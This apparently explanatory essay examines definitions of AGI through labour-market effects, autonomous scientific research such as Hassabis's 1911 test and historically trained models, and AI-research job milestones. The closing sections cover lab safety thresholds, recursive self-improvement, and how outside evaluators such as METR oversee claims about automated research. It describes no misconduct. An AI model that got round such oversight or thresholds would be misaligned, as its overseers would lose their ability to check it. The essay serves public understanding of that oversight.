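Restrepo nevertheless finds that total wages would be no lower than before AGI, because people could always set up a zone without it and produce what they used to. He acknowledges that this argument fails if they would have to compete with the AI economy for land or energy. The finding also applies only to workers as a group, so wages in a single occupation can still fall. They drop at once if compute is plentiful and AI suddenly learns the last task in the occupation that it couldn't do, but adjust gradually if compute is the limit.

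Computing capacity may seriously limit the replacement of workers at first. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers perform about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so together the computers would match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. The computer estimate dates from 2023, and capacity has grown a great deal since. AI also doesn't need as much computation as a brain for every task, as GPT-5's low costs on GDPval show. But the estimates illustrate how AGI could exist for years before there were enough chips to replace most workers.

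### Losing a job to a machine that isn't general

The loss of a job also does not show that a machine has general intelligence, because a job can disappear without a machine that can do anything else. "Calculator" was once a job title, and Mazeika and colleagues point out that the electronic calculators that took over the job, like the threshing machine, could not do the workers' next jobs. A company can also cut a job because customers no longer want the product, or replace a designer with a library of templates.

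The evidence becomes stronger as the range of jobs grows. Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI able to automate all current remote work would probably have enough general skill to learn new jobs as they appeared. They require that the AI not be overfitted, meaning tuned so closely to existing work that it fails on anything different. This rules out Marcus's separate machine for every job.

### The labour market in late 2026

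US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, and payrolls shrank by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That averages about 5,000 a month, in a country with more than 160 million workers, and there were only 1,200 in October. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, compares the layoffs with 319,000 extra construction jobs from building data centres.

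These counts could be wrong in either direction. Goldman includes only cuts that companies announced and blamed on AI, according to CFi.CN's *高盛AI报告* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. A company may blame AI for cuts caused by falling sales. Another may let AI take over work and not replace people who leave, which no count of layoffs would include. Different counts also give different impressions. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted more than 100,000 cuts attributed to AI in the first half of 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*.

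Hiring data may show more of AI's effect than layoff data, because in what Goldman describes as a "low-hire, low-fire" market, that effect could consist largely of jobs that employers never advertise. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Stanford study from August that found employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations was about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that people who lose jobs exposed to AI are taking about five weeks longer to find another, and that those aged 35 and over are the worst affected.

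If AGI means AI that has already replaced most workers, these figures show that it doesn't exist yet. They are much weaker evidence about what AI can do. Unemployment of 4.0% is what one would expect without AGI, but also in the first months after its arrival, while companies were still testing it, rewriting contracts and waiting for chips. CFi.CN reports that only about a quarter of American companies use AI at all, and earlier technologies such as electricity took years or decades to spread.

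Employment figures are still some evidence about AI capability. A company that could safely replace half its office staff at a tenth of the cost would have a strong reason to do it, and so would its competitors. Each month without large job losses therefore makes it less likely that cheap, reliable replacements for most office workers are already on sale. But the absence of job losses does little to rule out AI that could do the work but is too expensive, needs too much checking or was released only last month.

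Mass unemployment wouldn't prove that AGI existed, since a recession or many narrow programs could cause it. Data from inside companies would be better evidence. Unlike unemployment and layoff figures, it could show whether one system can move from job to job without engineers rebuilding it, and how much of its work people still have to check.

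## Defining AGI by autonomous scientific research

Several writers consider scientific research the job that matters most, because a machine that could do it without human help could improve the tools and methods everyone else works with. They relate research to AGI in different ways. Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, defines AGI as an artificial scientist. Demis Hassabis proposes one great discovery as a test of AGI. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, asks when AI could take over research and leaves open whether that AI would be AGI.

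### Bennett's artificial scientist

Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, defines AGI as a system that "adapts at least as generally as a human scientist". He treats intelligence as the ability to adapt with limited resources. One system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, and others too. He also rates a system higher if it needs less data and energy, much as Chollet's definition favours systems that need less practice.

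An artificial scientist has to decide which experiments are worth doing, plan them and carry them out. Bennett thinks this takes motives and an ability to learn cause and effect. Patients who take a new drug may recover faster only because they were healthier to begin with, and a good experiment can rule that out. The system also has to balance exploring with using what it already knows. A chemist with a month of funding left has to choose between refining a catalyst that works and trying one that nobody has tested.

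Bennett objects to the Legg-Hutter and Chollet definitions because they treat intelligence as a property of software alone. The same program can succeed or fail depending on the hardware that runs it and the surroundings it acts in, so he wants to judge program, hardware and surroundings together. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 illustrate his point, since they differed only because of the harness.

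Bennett's definition is still incomplete. If a machine can read every paper in biology but can't handle a pipette, and a biologist can do the reverse, neither can do everything the other can, so comparing them doesn't settle whether the machine is an AGI. He also doesn't specify which human scientist the machine has to match.

### Hassabis's test and Karnofsky's process

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Hassabis proposed training an AI system only on what people knew up to 1911, then testing whether it could derive general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said, according to the translation in The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*.

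Hassabis treats this as a test for AGI, which he defines separately as a system with all the cognitive abilities that humans have. Heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* quotes him as adding, "And I mean all." He thinks that to be of real benefit, AI has to come up with groundbreaking conjectures itself, not just solve somebody else's.

*Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (Karnofsky, 2021) describes a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", or PASTA, meaning AI that could take over essentially "all of the human activities needed to speed up" progress in science and technology. PASTA can be one system or a collection. Karnofsky imagines some AIs writing papers, others checking them for errors and "manager" AIs assigning the work. Marcus's complaint about a separate machine for every job doesn't apply, because Karnofsky never says that PASTA is generally intelligent.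 He introduced the idea partly to avoid arguments about AGI, and thinks something narrower could change the world as much as AGI would.

Karnofsky identifies this kind of AI by its effect on the world, but the definition only requires PASTA to be able to automate the work. It also doesn't specify how much faster science must become. AI that made science 5% faster and AI that made it a hundred times faster could both qualify, although Karnofsky clearly has something closer to the second in mind.

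### Why choose research

Language models have read most textbooks, so they may be able to pass an exam by remembering the answers. Research is an attractive test for them because new results aren't in any textbook. Takagi (2023), in *Speculative Exploration on the Concept of Artificial Agents Conducting Autonomous Research*, defines research as an attempt to produce knowledge that is new to a particular society, and warns that a machine copying human methods might only discover things that are new to itself.

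Brute-force calculation is another shortcut, besides memory. Volunteers' computers have found record-breaking prime numbers by checking one candidate after another. Those primes were new to everyone, but finding them took a lot of arithmetic and no general intelligence.

Research is more demanding when the researcher also has to choose the question. Someone taking an exam is given the question and can usually assume it has an answer. A scientist who chooses a poor question can spend ten years answering it correctly without teaching anyone anything useful. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024) argues that intelligence as engineers currently build it is not enough to automate progress, and includes posing relevant questions among the abilities an artificial scientist needs.

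Karnofsky focuses on research because of its effect on everything else. He argues that the number of human minds limits innovation, and the human population grows slowly. AI that could do research could also find cheaper ways to make more AI, which could then do more research. That is a good reason for governments to watch for PASTA, but it doesn't show that PASTA would have general intelligence, since a technology can be important without being intelligent, as the steam engine was.

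### People who never do research

Most people never do scientific research, yet they are the usual model of general intelligence. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) describes AGI as computer systems with "the general cognitive capabilities typical for humans". A machine that never had an original scientific idea would meet that description if it could learn to be a nurse, a bus driver or a shopkeeper as readily as people do, but it might not meet Bennett's definition.

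Bennett could reply that capacity matters, not occupation. The bus driver might have become a scientist with enough training, and many doctoral students who are not geniuses produce small but new results. This reply works if "research" means ordinary research of this kind.

Thousands of physicists could read the literature of 1911, but Einstein was the one who turned it into general relativity. If doing the same, as in Hassabis's test, were necessary for general intelligence, almost every physicist of the time would have lacked it. Hassabis avoided this problem in New Delhi by describing success only as sufficient for AGI. His definition of AGI is less clear, because "all the cognitive abilities that humans have" could mean those of a typical person or everything that any person has ever been able to do, Einstein included. The second reading is close to some definitions of superintelligence.

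### Adam and AlphaFold

Narrow machines have already contributed to science. Adam, a robot scientist built by Ross King and colleagues at Aberystwyth University, studied yeast genetics and could do nothing outside this kind of biology. Biologists knew that yeast cells contained certain enzymes but not which genes produced them. Adam proposed candidate genes, chose experiments to test them, grew the yeast with its own laboratory equipment and used the results to choose the next experiments. In 2009 its makers reported that it had tested 20 hypotheses and found support for 12.

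AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of building blocks. It solved a problem that had occupied biologists for about fifty years, and Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2024. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, Collins counts protein folding among the discoveries that computers can make in a "closed space", where people have already settled what the data are. He contrasts this with deciding what should count as data. BACON, a program from around 1980, supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but Collins points out that its data already fitted the laws.

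Adam is a stronger counterexample than AlphaFold to defining AGI by autonomous scientific research. AlphaFold shows that a narrow system can make discoveries, but people chose the problem and decided what to do with the predictions. Adam completed the whole cycle of hypothesis, experiment and revision, so if that is what autonomous research means, it met the standard in 2009.

Supporters of the criterion can ask for more breadth. Takagi reserves the term for a single agent that can do research in various fields, such as history, mathematics and physics, and calls an agent more general the more fields it covers. But requiring original work in every field would exclude all human scientists. A fairer requirement is that the system can learn a field it has never studied and do new work there, with about as much training as a doctoral student gets. Adam would fail, and a good human scientist would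 usually pass. This requirement is also the closest to what Bennett means by adapting. As with jobs, however, the definition then depends mainly on the ability to learn something new, and research only sets the level of ability required.

### What "autonomous" means

Takagi takes "autonomous" to mean working without human intervention, prior design or preparation. Nothing could fully meet that standard, since people design every AI system and teachers prepare every human scientist. Takagi therefore treats autonomy as a matter of degree. However, less human involvement can mean several different things.

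| | Adam | AlphaFold | A doctoral student | A system taking the 1911 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the problem? | Its makers chose the field, and Adam chose the hypotheses | Researchers | The student and supervisor | The examiner |
| Who supplies the equipment? | Its makers, with a technician to restock it | Google DeepMind | The university | The examiner |
| Who judges the result? | Adam, and then people who repeated some experiments by hand | Biologists who had measured the real shapes | The supervisor, examiners and reviewers | The examiner, who knows the answer |
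| Who decides when to stop? | Its makers, who set the task | Researchers | The student and supervisor, or whoever pays | The examiner |

Needing others to provide equipment matters least in judging whether an AI system does research autonomously. Einstein relied on astronomers with telescopes to check his predictions, and people don't generally think less of his theory for that. A laboratory that supplies an AI system with chips and chemicals is supporting it much as a university supports its researchers.

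Choosing the problem matters more, although people can share the choice. "Find a treatment for malaria" leaves almost all the scientific decisions to the researcher, whereas "test whether this compound blocks this enzyme" leaves very few. A claim of autonomous research tells readers little unless it includes the instructions. (OpenAI's goal of an AI research intern, for instance, implies somebody to set the assignments.)

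Judgement is the part of research that people can most easily supply without noticing. Suppose a system proposes a thousand theories and a physicist picks out the right one. The system has produced a discovery, but it couldn't distinguish it from the 999 mistakes. Deciding when to stop also takes judgement. A limit on computing time doesn't reduce the system's autonomy, just as the end of a grant doesn't reduce a scientist's. But if a person decides that the system has found the answer and tells it to stop, that person has done part of the science.

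### How hindsight gets into the 1911 test

Hassabis's test is meant to reward discovery instead of memory, but the people running it already know that gravity was the problem to work on and that it had a solution. If they ask a model to reconcile gravity with special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space, time and motion, they reveal one of Einstein's most important decisions, his choice of problem.

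In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction works out what follows from known rules, induction finds a rule in many examples, and abduction invents a hypothesis to explain something puzzling. Zahavy argues that induction could not have led to general relativity because there was so little data to learn from. He accepts that a language model could plausibly do the deduction if given Einstein's premises, but he thinks it can't make the "jump" to those premises.

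The best-known part of that jump is a thought experiment about a lift. A person in a closed lift can't tell whether their feet press on the floor because of gravity or because something is pulling the lift upwards ever faster. Einstein concluded that the two are equivalent. If Zahavy is right, a prompt that describes the lift gives the model what it was supposed to find.

The date of the cut-off causes the same problem. Einstein had published the equivalence principle by 1908, and in 1911 he used it to predict that gravity bends starlight. A model trained on a complete library of 1911 would have both papers. It would still have to work out that gravity is curvature, find the right mathematics and get the equations right, which took Einstein four more years. But a test of Zahavy's jump would need an earlier cut-off, of about 1906.

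People can also disagree about how large a conceptual leap a discovery required. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) proposes a 1905 version of the test, in which AI would have to discover special relativity. It raises the objection that language models recombine what they have read, whereas special relativity meant abandoning the existing framework. But *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) says Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism already contained the seed of special relativity. If so, recombining existing ideas well might have been enough to discover it, and passing the 1905 test would be weaker evidence of a conceptual leap.

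### What counts as deriving the theory

A test for AGI needs a passing standard. The *Parallel Physical Worlds* paper divides a physicist's routine work into finding a regularity, formulating it so that others can apply it, using it to make predictions, and reviewing it. A system could do some of these well and others badly. It might write down Einstein's equations but be unable to calculate anything from them, or have the right ideas but write the wrong equations.

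In 1913 Einstein published a theory that already treated gravity as curved space and time, but its equations were wrong. The theory accounted for less than half of a small shift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had long been unable to explain. Only a lenient examiner might have passed Einstein that year.

Requiring a system to accept everything general relativity implies would be too strict, since even Einstein didn't. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) recounts that in 1917 Einstein found his equations didn't allow a universe of constant size, and changed them to avoid this result. In 1929 Edwin Hubble's observations of distant galaxies showed that the universe is expanding, as the original equations had predicted. A sensible pass mark would be equations that another physicist could use to calculate Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight, with an argument for them that doesn't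 depend on anything learned after 1911.

The word "independently" is also a problem, because Einstein had help. Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician and former classmate, introduced him to the geometry of curved spaces and co-wrote the 1913 paper. His friend Michele Besso worked with him on the Mercury calculation. Collins argues more broadly that scientists belong to a community that invents new language for unforeseen problems. An AI system working alone would face a harder task than Einstein did, but one that could talk to a modern physicist would pick up hints. Several copies of the model could criticise one another's work instead, although they would probably miss the same errors.

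*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general version in which AI has to rediscover known breakthroughs such as relativity, evolution or quantum mechanics. The AI could ask for experiments, and the examiners would turn down any that were impossible at the time. General relativity is only one discovery in one field, a weakness that no choice of prompt can fix but that a wider range of breakthroughs would help with. It took a lot of mathematics and very little data, while Darwin spent years studying specimens and writing to pigeon breeders. A machine can easily be good at one science and bad at another. Kenneth Chang (2026), in *Определена отрасль знаний, где ИИ бессилен*, the Russian reprint of a New York Times article, reports that AI has revolutionised parts of mathematics but that physics is different.

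### Models that have read only old books

Telling an ordinary model to ignore everything after 1911 won't work, because such prompts don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when it bears on a question only indirectly (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig et al., 2026, *Time Machine Experiments*). Researchers therefore have to train a new model on old text.

Several groups have built such models. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, cite Hassabis's question as one reason for doing so. They trained talkie on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published before 1931. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913 and compared it with other models on school science questions.

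| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Easier science questions | Harder science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 37% | 24% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43% | 28% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 56% | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B, a modern model | 2025 | 4 billion | 77% | 52% |

Most of the questions have four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%. On the harder set, GPT-1900 did no better than that and TypewriterLM only slightly better. Some questions assume modern knowledge, which puts these models at a disadvantage, but a system that struggles with school science is unlikely to be able to do research like Einstein's.

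Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and tried to get it to produce quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. According to Science and Technology Daily's *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026), which draws on a report in Nature, Hla gave the model descriptions of observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, as well as Einstein's thought experiment about a lift. The model once answered that light breaks up into a great many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It mostly failed, producing plausible physics language with no sign of understanding how the phenomena were related.

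The remark about pulses shows why grading is difficult. It stands out to modern readers because they know about photons, but a physicist in 1900 would have had no reason to prefer it to the model's other answers. The failures are also weak evidence, because few people would have expected a small model trained on little text to discover relativity, even with a generous hint.

A stronger model would need more text. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which is far behind the best systems of 2026. Less text survives from before 1912, and much of it is irrelevant. Luo and colleagues' collection includes only 70 million tokens of Royal Society papers, about 0.1% of the total. The whole collection is in English, whereas Einstein published in German.

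A lack of training data is a weak excuse for the models, because a person reading eight hours a day would need more than 700 years to finish TypewriterLM's 54 billion tokens, and Einstein needed far less. On Bennett's definition, needing that much data is itself a shortcoming. A failure in the 1911 test could therefore count against current training methods without proving Zahavy's claim that language models are incapable of the jump in principle.

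A success would raise the opposite worry, that the answer had leaked into the training data. Old books can carry wrong dates, modern introductions or later footnotes. Despite filtering, talkie's output includes information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Training a model to hold a conversation can also introduce modern material. Levine and colleagues used Claude to grade talkie's answers during this training, and a smaller version of the model then answered in numbered lists like those on a modern website. Luo and colleagues took more care, allowing only answers whose words came from the old source text, apart from a few common function words. To support a claim that a model had rediscovered relativity, researchers would need to search its training data for every later mention of the theory.

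### Invented worlds

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests testing AI on an artificial world with hidden laws, rather than on a historical discovery, and asking it for a simple theory of that world. No old book could contain the answer, and examiners could make as many worlds as they liked, so a lucky guess would matter less.

Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and colleagues had already tried something similar in July 2025. As Science and Technology Daily describes it, they gave a model trained on orbits several imaginary planetary systems, all obeying Newton's law of gravity. The model produced a different law for each system, and all of them were wrong. A model can predict where a planet will go next without understanding why, so a test that scored only the predictions could miss this failure. Mullainathan was more impressed by the AI system that disproved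 a conjecture of Paul Erdős in May 2026. He called the disproof a real conceptual advance, although it combined ideas already in the mathematical literature.

AI might do well in artificial worlds and rediscover old theories, yet find no new ones in physics. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* considers the possibility that the cause would be the state of physics rather than a weakness in the AI, because the age of simple theories that people can test may be over. In that case, a definition of AGI that required a new theory as important as Einstein's would exclude a machine as good as Einstein because it was built after that age had ended.

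## Defining milestones by research jobs

A research job is a more practical milestone than a discovery as great as Einstein's, because laboratories employ many people in such jobs and know roughly what they do. Companies and forecasters therefore name a position, such as intern, engineer or researcher, and ask when AI could fill it. These milestones mostly concern AI research. AI systems that could do that research could build more capable successors, a process called recursive self-improvement.

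### OpenAI's intern and researcher

In October 2025, OpenAI gave dates for two research milestones rather than debating when AGI would arrive. Altman called it "plausible" that the company would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*.

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first target. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as AI that can do "well-defined research tasks" under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The emphasis had shifted slightly since March, when Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, described the goal as an "autonomous" intern. The two descriptions are compatible if the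 system works alone once it has an assignment, but not if a person has to keep stepping in.

The 2028 target is vaguer. OpenAI describes an automated AI researcher that works "under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Fortune (2026) describes a system that could set its own research questions, and *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) describes one that could handle entire research projects. Heaven reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has in mind "a whole research lab in a data center".

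Matching the work of a researcher is a very different standard from matching the work of a laboratory. A new employee with a doctorate can run a project, but nobody expects that person to replace the colleagues who choose between projects, keep the computers working and catch each other's mistakes. If OpenAI announced in March 2028 that it had met its target, people who remembered different versions of the target could therefore reasonably disagree about whether it had.

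### The evidence for the intern

OpenAI's most widely reported figure was that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of an AI agent running, whether or not it makes progress, so someone who runs four agents for six hours each has used three agent-workdays. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

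Researchers were also running more experiments. In August, the number per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew a great deal over that period, so the agents may account for only part of the increase.

Success on delegated tasks is better evidence, since an intern is defined by carrying out tasks. OpenAI had an AI agent classify the outcomes of tasks that researchers had delegated, leaving out those with uncertain results. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

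OpenAI returned to the subject on 18 November with a second report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main results:

| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks that take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Success on tasks that take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% |
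| Agent-workdays per human workday | 3.1 (mid-August) | 5.7 |
| Median researcher's use of agents per day, at list prices | More than $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |

The 46% counts only tasks that agents completed without human intervention. The mix of tasks had also changed, which can raise the success rate even if the agents haven't improved. Suppose agents succeed at half of debugging tasks and a tenth of design tasks. If a third of the delegated tasks are debugging and the rest design, the overall success rate is 23%. If nine-tenths are debugging, it is 46%. But OpenAI's September report found that researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks over time, so the rise in success rates could instead understate the agents' improvement.

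These figures support a modest version of the intern claim. OpenAI's definition allows human direction, so the interventions don't contradict it. But the definition doesn't set a success rate, and it includes tasks that take a few days, whereas the longest tasks in the table take a person at most one working day. A manager might be happy with an intern who succeeds at a third of day-long assignments if failures do little harm and are easy to spot, but would do better without the intern if each failure takes an afternoon to find.

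In a survey of 101 OpenAI staff, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. The question was hypothetical, so the answers may not match what respondents would do if they actually had to make the trade.

### Which parts of the job agents do

OpenAI sorted its agents' work with a list of research tasks that Epoch AI had published in June. O\*NET, the American government's occupational database, lists tasks for computer and information research scientists, but they are as broad as analysing problems "to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks the work of a frontier laboratory into more than sixty narrower tasks and groups them into six phases. An earlier study, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, had found six similar areas.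 The researchers interviewed disagreed about the pace of automation, but all of them focused on software engineering when asked what AI would take over.

| Phase | What it includes | Evidence about OpenAI's agents in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Choosing what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources | High-level planning was a minimal share of what agents wrote, and people set the priorities |
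| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Staff credited people with the ideas sampled from GPT-6 Astra, but said agents helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Build | Code and datasets | Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January and kept growing |
| Run | Training and testing models, maintaining hardware | Use of agents to monitor runs rose notably |
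| Analyse | Interpreting experiments, models and outside work | Use grew between January and August |
| Communicate | Reporting findings, feedback and decisions | Use grew between January and August |

The agents did the most in the building and running phases, but their ability varied even there. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents passed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

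The tiny share of planning is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI measured it in tokens. A decision to abandon a project takes one sentence, which may be far shorter than the project's code, so planning might be a minimal share of agents' output even if they made every important decision at OpenAI. Stronger evidence comes from OpenAI's statement that people still judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. The researchers interviewed for the November report also criticised the agents' research judgement, though one had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

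Epoch also rates how far AI has automated each task, from 0 (no use) to 5 (little or no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large parts of the task while a person makes the decisions and combines the parts. At level 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises and approves the result. OpenAI's intern would mostly work at levels 3 and 4. An AI that could replace a researcher entirely would need to reach level 5 on every task the job still required.

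Anthropic applied the same scale to its own research. The Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) explains that the company drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records and internal messages and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated it. In August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. It did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

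### What an outside test would need

OpenAI defined what counts as an intern, chose the evidence and announced that it had met the definition. Anthropic used its own model to rate its model's work. Both companies made choices at every step that outsiders could not check. This doesn't mean that either exaggerated, and both published some unflattering results.

An independent test of the intern claim would need research tasks that OpenAI had not selected, including some that would take a skilled person several days. The examiners would have to set the instructions, budget and standard for success before the agents started, and record every time a person helped. They could also give the same tasks to human interns. Without that comparison, a success rate of 35% is hard to interpret, because good research assignments often carry a risk of failure.

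The examiners would also need access to unreleased models and the right to publish what they found. METR had such access at Anthropic between August and October 2026, when it studied whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic was reasonably concerned that confidential information would help its competitors. METR could still share its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted evidence. But readers have to trust METR's judgement of that evidence, much as they would otherwise have to trust Anthropic's.

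Staff surveys are a poor substitute. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated research and found that the staff survey behind it was of little use as evidence, partly because of its sample size and question framing. METR's earlier research had also shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. In September, Anthropic announced a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations in the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the evaluators will monitor figures such as the 26%.

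### Research jobs as safety thresholds

AI companies also use research jobs to decide when a model needs stronger precautions. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework each have two thresholds for AI research:

| Threshold | What AI would have to do | Cost condition | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
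| Anthropic, lower | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | None | Protection against theft of the model, and a written case that the company has reduced the risks of misaligned goals to an acceptable level |
| Anthropic, higher | Dramatically speed up AI progress, for instance by fitting two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one | None | Stronger protection and a similar written case |
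| OpenAI, "High" | Help every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | None | Security controls for high-risk models |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Outperform human research scientists, or produce a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | None | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
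| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Have substantially sped up AI progress | None | Stronger security |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Fully automate the work of any team at Google that improves AI | About the same total cost as the team | Stricter security still |

The job titles in these milestones don't reliably show which milestone demands more of AI. An intern and an entry-level researcher are similarly junior, but OpenAI's intern needs someone to define its tasks, while Anthropic's lower threshold requires AI to do all of a junior employee's work. OpenAI's "High" threshold refers to a more senior position, but AI could reach it by being very useful to researchers who kept all their responsibilities.

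Only Google DeepMind's automation threshold includes a cost limit. Under the others, a system that spent $10 million to do a week of a junior researcher's work could count, although no company would use it that way. Google DeepMind's wording is ambiguous because "any team" could mean at least one team or every team, and one team's work might be far easier to automate than every team's.

Half of the thresholds are partly or wholly about the pace of progress rather than a job, and AI could reach the two kinds at very different times. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Globaia reports METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, even though it cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts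 of training a model. This doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed its higher threshold, which uses the rate from 2018 to 2024 as its baseline. But research could apparently go almost twice as fast before AI is able to take over a single important researcher's job.

A company that watched only for full automation would miss a substantial speed-up in research before that point. METR argued that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report overlooked this possibility. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied heavily on evidence that was not public. A job threshold is easy to picture, but the danger comes from the speed of research, so a safety framework needs to measure that too.

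### The AI Futures Project's ladder

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, has a longer series of milestones that starts with programming and ends with superintelligence. Its best-known work is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which "superhuman coders" arrive before AI automates the rest of AI research. The forecasting model that the project published in December 2025 uses these definitions:

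| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Can do all the coding at a company trying to build AGI, replacing its whole coding staff |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Can fully automate AI research and development, so that human researchers are no longer needed |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Is further above the company's best researcher than that person is above its median researcher, by a factor of two |
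| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | Is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | Is further above the best humans than they are above the median professional, by a factor of two, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

An automated coder would do the coding in Epoch's building phase and in the other five, but people could still decide which experiments were worth coding. A superhuman AI researcher would have to cover all six phases or make some of them unnecessary. It could still be worse at law than a good lawyer, which is why the project has a separate milestone for matching experts in nearly every field. That milestone is closer to what many people mean by AGI, although comparing AI with top experts makes it stricter than most definitions.

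The original *AI 2027* definition of a superhuman coder was unusually complete because it specified what to measure. With 5% of its computing power, the company had to be able to run 30 times as many agents as it had research engineers, and each agent had to finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. The December definition of an automated coder is easier to remember, but the word "replacing" doesn't specify how quickly and cheaply the AI must work. Readers have to consult the model behind the definition to find out.

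The superintelligent researcher milestone is harder to measure because it depends on the scale chosen for ability. Suppose the median researcher produces one useful result a year and the best produces five. The gap is four results, so a superintelligent researcher, who must exceed the best by twice that gap, would produce 13 a year. Measured as a ratio, the gap is a factor of five, and doubling it means multiplying the best researcher's output by five twice, which gives 125. Both results fit the same definition. The choice of scale hardly matters for an automated coder, because a company can see whether it still needs its programmers.

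### When the job changes

These milestones all compare AI with people whose jobs AI is changing. OpenAI's September report predicts that researchers will spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate. There are already signs of this change. Attendance fell at the office hours that several OpenAI teams held to help researchers fix their experiments, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the company's lawyers and recruiters now produce more than 85% of their AI output with Codex, its coding agent.

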